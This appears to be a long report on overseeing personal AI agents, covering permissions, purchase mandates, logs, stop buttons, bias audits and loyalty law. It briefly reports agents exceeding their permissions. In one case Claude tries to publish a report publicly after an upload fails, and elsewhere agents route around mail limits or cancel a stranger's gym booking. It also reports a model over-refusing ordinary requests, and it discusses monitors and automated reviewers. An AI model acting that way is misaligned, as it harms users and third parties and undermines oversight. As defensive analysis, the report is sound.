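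*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that approval prompts include a plain summary of the action, a colour showing whether the user can undo it, and buttons to approve, reject or change it. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should wait. A prompt like this might have shown Matt Smith that his basket contained 72 eggs and let him remove them.

An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although some may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A plan may also leave out important details that emerge later. Heyneman could sensibly have approved "contact the organisers and ask for a speaking slot", because the price came up only afterwards.

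### Why a missing permission is stronger than an instruction

The model interprets an instruction such as "don't send anything without asking me" together with the rest of the text it reads, including the user's request, the emails and the results of its own earlier steps. The model may misjudge what the instruction covers, or the software may drop the instruction while shortening the text, as apparently happened with Summer Yue's inbox.

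Ordinary software outside the model enforces permissions. When the model produces a command to send an email, this software checks whether the agent may send email and blocks the command if it may not. The check works the same way however long the inbox is. Suppose an agent handles 20 emails a day and obeys a written ban on sending 999 times in 1,000. It would still send about seven unwanted emails a year, whereas an agent with no way to send email would send none.

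Zhang and colleagues similarly contrast conventional access controls, which either allow or deny access, with instructions in ordinary language, which are ambiguous and depend on context. Users still need such instructions because they are flexible enough to express requests that no permission setting can, such as "don't mention the divorce to my aunt".

For email, the most useful division of permissions is between reading, drafting and sending. An agent allowed to read and draft but not send can prepare forty replies overnight, and nobody receives one until the user presses send. This doesn't protect her from an agent that misreads her mail or hides an important message at the bottom of the inbox. She may also send the drafts without reading them, as can happen with any approval prompt.

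An agent may find a way around a missing permission. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated reviewer stopped it. A personal agent that can't send email through the mail app might open the same account in a web browser where the user is already logged in. The mail service therefore has to enforce the limit on everything the agent does with the account.

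Products don't always enforce the settings they show. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When set to "Needs approval", Claude's chatbot sometimes skipped the approval prompt and, in one test, created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser. Twelve of the 21 proposals enforced permissions through ordinary code or the user's decision rather than an AI model's judgement. None combined reliable enforcement with precisely defined rules and little work for the user.

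### Caps, delays and undo

A spending cap works best at the bank or payment service, which can refuse a charge even if the agent has lost track of the limit. A cap of $50 per purchase still allows ten purchases of $50, so the user also needs a limit on the total.

Neither cap would have prevented Heyneman's $31,000 bill, because his agent ran it up by sending text messages and there was no payment for a bank to block. Software can't easily detect when a friendly message amounts to a contract, but it can require approval before the agent writes to anyone who isn't in the user's contacts. That rule would have interrupted Heyneman's agent at its first message to the organisers, but it would also interrupt an agent that was only asking three plumbers for a quote.

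A list of allowed shops protects the user from unfamiliar sellers, but it also stops the agent from looking in places she would not have looked herself, which is part of the reason for using a shopping agent.

Delays and undo reduce the loss from a mistake, so the agent needs to ask less often. A mail service can hold each message for ten minutes, and a file system can keep deleted files in a bin for a month. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. A user who is asleep can't cancel, so an agent should not use a countdown for anything she can't reverse in the morning.

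### Rules that users set in advance

Standing rules could spare users from answering the same question every day. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve each action. In another, a model reviewed the actions first and referred only the doubtful ones to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

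| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, though after correction for multiple comparisons only the difference from approving every action was statistically reliable. Protection was weak mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreach, including 24 of the 56 actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. "Never" would have been the safest rule for private information, because both actions involving it were overreach, but only 10 of 35 people chose that rule.

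The automated reviewer correctly passed all seven overreach actions to users, who approved them 46 per cent of the time. Participants in every group felt very much in control, so a user's confidence in her settings is weak evidence of how well they protect her.

The study used a simulation with no real money or data at stake, and it can't establish why the group with standing rules approved more. It may also overstate how often people catch mistakes in daily life. More than a third of its actions were overreach, and half of those in Hossain and colleagues' study were forbidden, so participants in both had a reason to stay alert. A real user may see one bad request among several hundred good ones. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command, sometimes after 50 or more other prompts, and they caught a far smaller share. But Yan's prompts were in plain language, which made them easier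 to judge than the computer commands the testers saw.

Plain-language rules are also less certain to work than withholding a permission, because software has to decide which tools each rule covers. Separately from the experiment, Yan built a model-based classifier to make that decision. In a simulated test, it let through 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

### A purchase mandate, step by step

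A purchase mandate is a signed record of what an agent may buy, from whom and up to what price. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, sets out how an agent, a shop and a payment company can exchange and check such records. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, announced in April 2026 that it would draw on AP2 and a similar Mastercard system to write common standards for agent payments (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

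AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the money. Each is "open" while it contains only the user's limits, and "closed" once it names an exact basket. Suppose a user wants a shirt for under $30 and lets her agent buy it while she is at work. Based on AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

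1. The agent turns her request into open mandates, for example one shirt, at most $30, from either of two shops, valid until tonight.
2. A trusted screen shows her these limits. It must run on ordinary code without a language model. She confirms her identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the screen signs the mandates.
3. The agent chooses a shirt, and the shop returns a signed description of the basket.
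4. The agent writes closed mandates for this basket and signs them with its own digital key. They contain a hash, a code computed from the basket that no longer matches if anyone changes the contents.
5. The company that holds her card details compares the payment mandates with her limits. If they agree, it issues a token that allows this payment.
6. The shop compares the basket with her checkout limits and requests payment.
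7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket, and the charge goes through.
8. The agent receives signed receipts for the purchase and the payment. The company with her card details gets a copy of the payment receipt.

A user who is present can approve the exact basket herself. The shop can also send a purchase back to her for approval when it can't tell whether her limits allow it.

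Under AP2, an agent that forgets the $30 limit partway through the task can't get a token for a $300 coat, because another company checks the limit. But that check relies on the mandate the user signed at the start, and AP2 doesn't specify how an agent should turn her words into limits. If the agent writes $300 instead of $30 and she confirms without reading, the coat will pass every later check.

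According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the limits on payment can cover the payee, the amount, a total budget, repeated use and the payment method. None of them covers the quality of the product. An agent could overpay for a bicycle without exceeding its limit, and the signed records would show no violation.

### Linking a charge to its task

In August 2026 Luitel described a problem that signed purchases only partly solve. The user who had told her agent not to buy the shirt would not have signed a mandate, so a shop that required one would have refused the order. But her agent may hold a login that she approved weeks earlier, and a shop that accepts it has no record of her later instruction not to buy.

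Luitel proposes a task reference, a random code attached to every request the agent makes for one job. The provider would link the code to a signed record of the limits the user approved. The shop would check those limits before selling, and the provider, the shop and the payment service would all store the code. In the shirt example, the user would get a receipt showing that her agent had searched three shops and tried to check out, and that the purchase was blocked because she had not authorised it.

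A code that several companies share could also help them track the customer, so Luitel wants it to be short-lived and visible only to those involved in the task. AP2 already supplies some of the necessary evidence, but it doesn't specify how long companies must keep the records or how a customer can get them. The American standards agency NIST has begun work on agents' identity and permissions, but its draft plan from February 2026 starts with agents inside organisations and leaves consumer agents for later.

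### Readable records and a stop that works

A log is useful only if the user can understand it. Most people can follow an entry such as "Tuesday, 9.14: sent your home address to a buyer; can't be undone", but not three hundred lines of page addresses and commands. An agent's maker could list payments, outgoing messages and deletions first, with page visits below for anyone who wants them.

The software that carries out the actions should write this log, because a language model's account of its own work can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues built their system around a recorder that stores the commands an agent issued, rather than the agent's description of them. A monitor that used these records detected 89 per cent of 120 violations. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of violations that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

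A clearer record can still mislead people. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a better display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also made them falsely confident.

Users can check some of an agent's reports without help from the agent's maker. A text message from the bank confirms a charge, and the sent folder contains the exact words of an email. These checks work best when they reach the user directly. If the agent manages a user's inbox, it may file a restaurant's confirmation before she sees that the booking is for the wrong day.

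Without such checks, mistakes can stay hidden for a long time. Vogel cites a list of 59 agent incidents compiled by the security firm Manifold. Half took 70 days or more to discover, and security controls detected only 11.

A stop button must also work outside the model. A typed "stop" is just another message, and the agent may take several more steps before reading it. A proper stop button withdraws the agent's access to the user's accounts and cancels anything it has scheduled. Yue had no such button on her phone. Without one, the owner of an agent running on a home computer may still be able to withdraw its access to her email through her mail provider's website.

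Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, had no way within the app to withdraw its access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones still had it when the user reopened them.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. An agent that is moving a hotel booking may have cancelled the old room but not yet booked the new one when the user presses stop. The stop screen should therefore list what the agent has finished and what it has left half done.

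### Widening an agent's freedom

A user could start an agent on drafts and small orders and let it do more as it proves reliable. How long that should take depends on what a mistake would cost. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent actions, one can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. Setting p × c × L equal to k gives the error rate at which asking stops being worthwhile. With an attentive user and the figures used earlier:

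| Action | Asking stops being worthwhile below | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt the user can return | 1 error in 10 | 30 |
| Shirt with no returns | 1 error in 60 | 180 |
| $31,000 commitment | 1 error in 62,000 | 186,000 |

Someone who orders one item a week could let an agent make returnable purchases without approval after about seven months, but nobody will ever collect enough evidence to let an agent commit $31,000 alone. A good record of buying shirts is weak evidence of how an agent will handle contracts, just as its behavior in Yue's test inbox was weak evidence of how it would behave in her real one. Some of the evidence also has to be collected again when the model changes, since the new model may make different mistakes.

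The record is only as reliable as the user's checking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent is more independent than its settings suggest. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject a proposal. It also suggests showing them harmless proposals that contain a planted mistake, with the action blocked in advance. A personal agent could run this test a few times a year, though some users would resent being tricked.

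Yan suggests that after a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, an agent could offer a standing permission for that person only, which is narrower and safer than permission to send any email. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue rather than growing trust. An agent that learned from such approvals would base its rules on decisions the user made carelessly.

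### When checking costs more than it saves

A participant in Zhou and colleagues' study said of having to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself." That is reasonable for many errands. If booking a haircut by phone takes two minutes, four half-minute prompts use up all the time the agent could save.

Too many prompts can also leave people less protected than a few would. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for computer commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a closed environment, in which an agent can do little harm, as the safe alternative that takes a lot of work to maintain because users must configure each new ability.

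*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems in which agents performed better with a person involved than on their own, which weakens the case for removing people altogether. Spending caps, separate permissions and undo take the user some time to set up and almost none afterwards. With those in place, the user might need to approve only payments above the cap, messages to strangers and permanent deletions.

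An automated reviewer could reduce the prompts further, but it would sometimes be wrong too. Anthropic's reviewer missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the company's own test. Michael and Roesner also criticise such reviewers for giving users little insight or control.

The right number of prompts also varies by person. Vogel notes that an assistant can be transformative for people stretched by caregiving or a disability. Someone who finds it painful to read a screen may value avoiding each interruption at several dollars instead of 25 cents. She could sensibly let her agent buy a nonreturnable $30 shirt without asking, and still want it to ask before spending $31,000.

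## Testing for bias and requiring loyalty to the user

An approval prompt can't reveal a bias, because it shows the user only one decision. If her agent suggested a good cleaner, she would approve the choice just as readily even if the agent had been passing over people with names like Fatima all year. Finding the bias takes someone who can compare thousands of decisions.

### How many decisions it takes

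The number of pairs that a paired audit needs, N, depends on the size of the gap, d, and on the share of pairs in which changing the name changes the answer, q:

N ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to one in twenty, and the 0.84 gives the audit a four-in-five chance of finding a real gap. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, the name changed the answer in 5.8 per cent of pairs. At that rate, finding a gap of 2 percentage points takes:

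7.84 × 0.058 / 0.02² ≈ 1,140 pairs

A household's everyday decisions reveal much less, because they don't come in pairs. Suppose a household looks for a cleaner, plumber or babysitter once a month, and each time the agent cuts thirty listings to five. That makes 360 decisions a year. If half the listings come from each group, the number needed per group is:

n ≈ 7.84 × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of listings the agent keeps, one in six. The table compares the two methods.

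| Gap | Pairs in an audit | Everyday decisions, both groups | Years for one household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,140 | 10,900 | 30 |
| 1 point | 4,550 | 43,600 | 121 |
| 0.5 points | 18,200 | 174,200 | 484 |

Even after thirty years, the household would have learned little, because its provider would have replaced the model many times and the two groups might have differed in experience or price as well as name.

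A large provider could collect the same number of decisions in minutes. If one in a hundred of Muse's 2.5 million daily users asked for a shortlist like this, the agent would make 750,000 such decisions a day and would reach 10,900 in about 21 minutes. The provider would still have to rerun some requests with only the name changed, because a large number of decisions doesn't make the groups comparable.

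### Audits by providers and outsiders

An audit is cheap compared with building an agent. At a hypothetical price of two cents per reading, 1,140 pairs, or 2,280 readings, would cost about $46. Each extra task, group or kind of clue would add to the cost, but a hundred audits of this size would still cost less than $5,000.

Making the test realistic is harder. Researchers have mostly tested models, not finished products such as Muse or Dots. An audit of a finished agent should include a full memory, long and messy messages, and cases where only one person can win, because earlier experiments under such conditions revealed biases that did not appear in simpler tests.

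A provider should run the audit before release and again after every model update. It should also repeat the audit on a regular schedule, because Gemini's preference for the top row of a shop's page grew within a month while the version name stayed the same.

Providers can test a model before anyone uses it, but they decide which results to publish. Workday, for example, has kept its bias tests confidential. An outside auditor has less reason to hide a bad result, but usually can't see an unreleased model or the options an agent rejected when acting for real users. One solution would be for outsiders to write the test and keep its contents secret until the provider has to run it.

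### Hiding names and other clues

Removing names eliminated almost all of the gender bias in the experiment with Japanese résumés. An agent could use ordinary software to replace each name with a label such as "Applicant 14" before the model reads the messages, and restore the names once the shortlist is ready.

Other details, such as someone's college, can still reveal their background, as Karvonen and Marks showed. To reduce the bias, they found the patterns inside a model that correspond to race and gender and neutralised them while the model worked. This kept the bias below 2.5 percentage points in every test, compared with up to 12 points without it, and largely preserved the models' performance. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that rents its model usually can't use it.

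Hiding clues also makes an agent less useful. Without a surname, it can't check a plumber's licence or notice that one of the people asking about the spare room is the user's cousin, so those checks have to wait until after the shortlist. Rewriting every message in the same plain style would hide that someone writes in a second language, but it could also lose an important fact. If a provider deletes every sign of group membership from its records, it can't use those records to check whether its agent treats groups equally.

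The user's own details need more care, because some answers should depend on them. An agent could leave her name and pronouns out of a question about salary but include her sex in a question about symptoms. Somebody has to decide which questions should include such details, and a mistake about symptoms could be far more serious than a low salary suggestion.

### Shuffling the options

Since telling a model to ignore position barely helps, the agent's software has to vary the order. Suppose a model compares two cleaners and picks the better one 90 per cent of the time when she is listed first but only 40 per cent when she is listed second. If the order is random, the model picks her 65 per cent of the time. If the agent runs the comparison five times, randomising the order each time, and takes the majority choice, it picks her about 76 per cent of the time.

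Voting also strengthens any bias that doesn't depend on the order of the options. If a name makes the model prefer one of two equally good cleaners 60 per cent of the time, the majority of five votes will favour that cleaner 68 per cent of the time. A provider should therefore hide the names before it uses voting.

A method that needs less computation is to run the comparison once in each order and check whether the two answers agree. In the first example, they would differ 58 per cent of the time, and in those cases the agent could show the user both cleaners. When they agreed, the agreed answer would be the better cleaner 86 per cent of the time. All these figures are invented and assume that the runs are independent.

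### Asking instead of guessing

An agent must infer what its user wants from the request, earlier conversations, past behaviour and any demographic details it has, according to *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, a review of earlier research (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026). Giving the model a description of the user can improve its choices in simple tasks. But models follow uncommon preferences poorly and sometimes fall back on stereotypes.

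An agent can avoid some of this guesswork by asking the user. Agents that knew more about the user showed smaller position effects in Allouah and colleagues' simulated shop and got better deals in Pan and colleagues' negotiations. Neither study tested whether asking makes an agent fairer to third parties. It could make the agent less fair if the user answers that she wants "someone who speaks perfect English" for a job that hardly needs it.

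Agents tend to treat a stated preference as an absolute rule, so asking the user "Would you pay $5 more for much better reviews?" is better than asking "Is price important?" A question is worth interrupting the user for only if different answers would lead the agent to make different choices.

### Comparing several models

Using more than one model helps reduce bias when the models' biases differ. When GPT-4.1 chose among eight equally attractive products, the first place in the top row had a 37 per cent chance of being chosen, and several other places had only a 4 per cent chance. If an agent used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash at random for each purchase, the chances would range from about 6 to 20 per cent, closer to the 12.5 per cent each place would have without position bias. But all three models favoured the top row, so its four products would still get about 69 per cent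 of purchases instead of half.

A second opinion does not protect against a bias that all the models share. All four models in Born and colleagues' study suggested lower salaries for women, so a user who consulted all four would only have become more confident in a bad figure. Reusens and colleagues point out that leading models learn from overlapping text and have similar designs and later training, which makes shared biases more likely. Asking three models also costs about three times as much as asking one and may give three companies access to the user's mail.

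### What a duty of loyalty would forbid

Hiding names and shuffling options can correct accidental biases, but a provider has little reason to correct a bias that earns it money. A duty of loyalty would require the provider to put the user's interests before its own and its partners', as lawyers must already do for their clients. The law calls people who owe this duty fiduciaries.

In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that companies that develop or run consumer agents should owe users a duty of loyalty. Such a company would have to disclose referral fees and other arrangements that could influence the agent. It could not materially harm users by steering them towards its partners, for example by booking an affiliated hotel without mentioning a cheaper one with better reviews. It could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the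 user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. The agent would also need the user's consent before taking some high-stakes actions.

Under these rules, Meta could probably still charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale, as long as it disclosed the fee and the fee didn't lead Muse to make worse choices for users. A paired audit could check whether the fee affects Muse's recommendations by changing only which seller pays and comparing the results.

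Companies, not the software, would owe the duty of loyalty. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that American courts would create this duty from existing law, so they want Congress to create it, starting with sectors such as finance and health care. They also think lawsuits by users would not be enough, because users can't see that an agent has steered them and each usually loses little. So they want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency.

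### How Consumer Reports and Stanford propose to measure loyalty

Consumer Reports, a non-profit organisation that tests products, is working with Stanford on agents that are "loyal by design". Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit* says such agents should disclose incentives, manage conflicts of interest and let users take their preferences to another service. It also calls for evaluators to judge agents by measurable results for consumers.

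The joint project, *Loyal Agents*, plans to set up a neutral rating service and test agents' loyalty in closed environments, with language models as judges. It is also developing a protocol that connects chatbots to separate memory managers. This could make it easier to leave a disloyal agent, because the user wouldn't have to teach the next one everything again.

Greenwood (2026) wrote a first test for the project in *Loyal Agent Evals*. In April, he had found that the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok included no defined duty of loyalty. He proposes that companies selling agents promise specific behaviour in their contracts, such as never letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosure. A second document would record the user's limits, including approved shops and maximum prices. Software companies that serve law firms often already accept limited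 duties of this kind, because those firms need their clients' confidential information protected.

Greenwood put such a contract into the instructions of GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and gave it 47 requests. The model passed all 7 business cases and 33 of the 40 consumer cases. In each failure, it refused a request it should have carried out. It wouldn't recommend a restaurant, for example, because its list of approved shops contained only Apple and Amazon.

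The test provides little evidence about loyalty, because only three of the 47 cases contained a conflict of interest that the scoring could check. The model passed all three, but a model that failed 60 per cent of the time would still do so about one time in 16. In one of the three cases, the model recommended three televisions without clearly disclosing its links to television sellers, as it was supposed to. It still passed, though the judging model gave it only 0.5 out of 1.

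Instructions to be loyal can also backfire, as they did with GPT-5.1 in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment.

### Cost, vagueness and divided control

A loyal agent may have to charge its users more. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, expects duties of this kind to strain businesses that depend on advertising and profiling, and to push them towards subscriptions or flat fees. If a provider earned 3 per cent on the $200 a month that a user spends through her agent, it would have to charge her $72 a year to replace that income. The sponsored flights in Wu and colleagues' experiment cost about $300 extra, so avoiding one such booking would cover the fee for about four years. A user who seldom buys anything might pay more in fees than she saves, and one who can't afford a subscription might have no agent at all. Greenwood suggests that companies could sell loyalty as a premium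 service, which would leave the people with the least money relying on agents that have no duty of loyalty to them.

The duty is also unclear in some cases. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs much more than she expected. The booking would be disloyal if it was made for a secret commission, but otherwise the agent may have guessed wrong. An agent that takes the first acceptable listing because its provider wants to save on computing is harder to classify, because the provider gains and the user may lose even though no seller has paid anyone.

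In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues object that the law of agency assumes one agent serving one person. But the company that trains a model, the company that runs it, the developer who builds the agent and the user all influence what an AI agent does. Placing a duty on companies answers another of their objections, that software can't fear a lawsuit, but it would still be hard to prove which company caused a bad choice.

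Agency law also requires informed consent from both sides before one agent may serve both. A provider with millions of users will often represent the buyer and the seller in the same deal, as Anthropic's models did throughout Project Deal. Each user would need to know this, and the provider would have to keep each user's price limit from the other's agent.

### When the user's wishes harm others

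An agent that is perfectly loyal to its user could be worse for everyone else. An agent in Melbourne cancelled a stranger's gym reservation, which moved its user up the waiting list. A landlord might want an agent that quietly drops applicants with foreign names. Human agents are only obliged to follow lawful instructions, so a duty of loyalty would not excuse a company whose agent broke discrimination law for a landlord.

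That limit does less for people the law doesn't protect. American housing law lets people choose their flatmates freely, so an agent that rejected applicants because of their names could be both loyal and lawful. The provider could still refuse such requests under its own rules, but it would then put a stranger's interest before its user's wishes.

Greenwood's test shows how easily a measure of loyalty can overlook third parties. One request was to write a bank a credit report on a man called John Doe. The model refused on privacy grounds, which counted as a failure because the expected answer was to write the report carefully. The request didn't specify whether John Doe had agreed. A test that also covered third parties would need separate scores for how the agent treats them and how well it serves the user.

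### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, would add a form of this duty to American law. Warner is the only sponsor, and the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to its official record (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The committee does not appear to have voted on it, so none of the bill's duties apply yet.

The wording in the table comes from the June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main duties in the bill as introduced.

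| Duty in the draft | What it could mean for a personal agent |
|---|---|
| Not to benefit the agent "to the detriment of the user" | No steering to a sponsored flight at twice the price |
| To follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations | No buying a shirt after an instruction not to buy |
| To avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to the user | No sending a home address to a stranger without good reason |
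| To act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person | No paying for 72 eggs that nobody ordered |
| To use data only for the service | No advertising, profiling or sale of data |
| To keep real-time records of actions | The user can ask to see what the agent did |
| Not to pass on authority without specific permission | No hiring another company's agent unasked |

Users could not waive these duties, even by accepting a provider's terms. Providers would have to register with the FTC, which could remove them from the register for violations. The agency would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

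The first duty forbids a benefit to the agent, but a commission benefits the provider. A court might well treat the two as the same, but clearer wording would avoid the argument. The draft also holds providers responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations and requires them to take reasonable measures against them. A careful provider might therefore face no consequences if its agent buys a single unwanted shirt. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no express right to sue. As Davis Wright Tremaine notes, the bill does not settle who pays when an agent acts without authority.

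The duties would apply to agents only when they deal with online platforms that have more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. These platforms would have to give registered agents access on fair terms, so a shop as large as Amazon could no longer exclude an agent just because it belonged to a competitor. The bill would not cover a small local directory of cleaners. Someone running OpenClaw at home for her own use would count as a provider and have to register with the FTC before her agent could get this access.

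The draft bill doesn't require any test for bias. Its section on non-discrimination protects agents from unfair treatment by platforms but doesn't mention the people an agent screens. An agent's records have to cover the actions it took, so they may leave out the twenty-nine cleaners it rejected. However, the FTC could recognise independent certifiers whose standards go beyond the bill, and a certifier could require paired audits and records of rejected options. Certifiers would not be allowed to get most of their revenue from a single provider or platform.

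Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* objected that the June draft depends on conditions that did not exist yet, such as private and secure dealings between agents and platforms. NIST would find or write technical standards for verifying agents, but Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that providers would not have to use them, and suggest making their use a condition of registration.

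### The EU AI Act and private use

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight would rarely apply to an agent someone uses privately. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their output, guard against automation bias, override decisions and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign competent people to oversee them.

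Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring, but not ordinary shopping, email or calendars. The Act exempts individuals from the duties of a deployer (someone who uses an AI system) when they use one for purely personal, non-professional activities. A user in Lyon who asks her agent to find a cleaner therefore has no legal duty to oversee it.

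The exemption covers the user but not the provider. A company that marketed an agent for screening job applicants would have to build in human oversight once the high-risk rules take effect, even if some customers used the agent at home. A self-employed architect who used it to choose an assistant would be acting professionally and would have duties of her own. The rules are less clear for a family that hires a full-time nanny, because recruitment is on the list but the family is acting privately. A landlord with several flats may be acting professionally, but choosing tenants is not on the list.

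Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty applies even if the system is not high-risk. In the EU, it should have let the man who came for Matt Robb's keyboard know that software had written "Yep I'm here!" It would not help a cleaner whom an agent left off a shortlist, because the agent never wrote to her.
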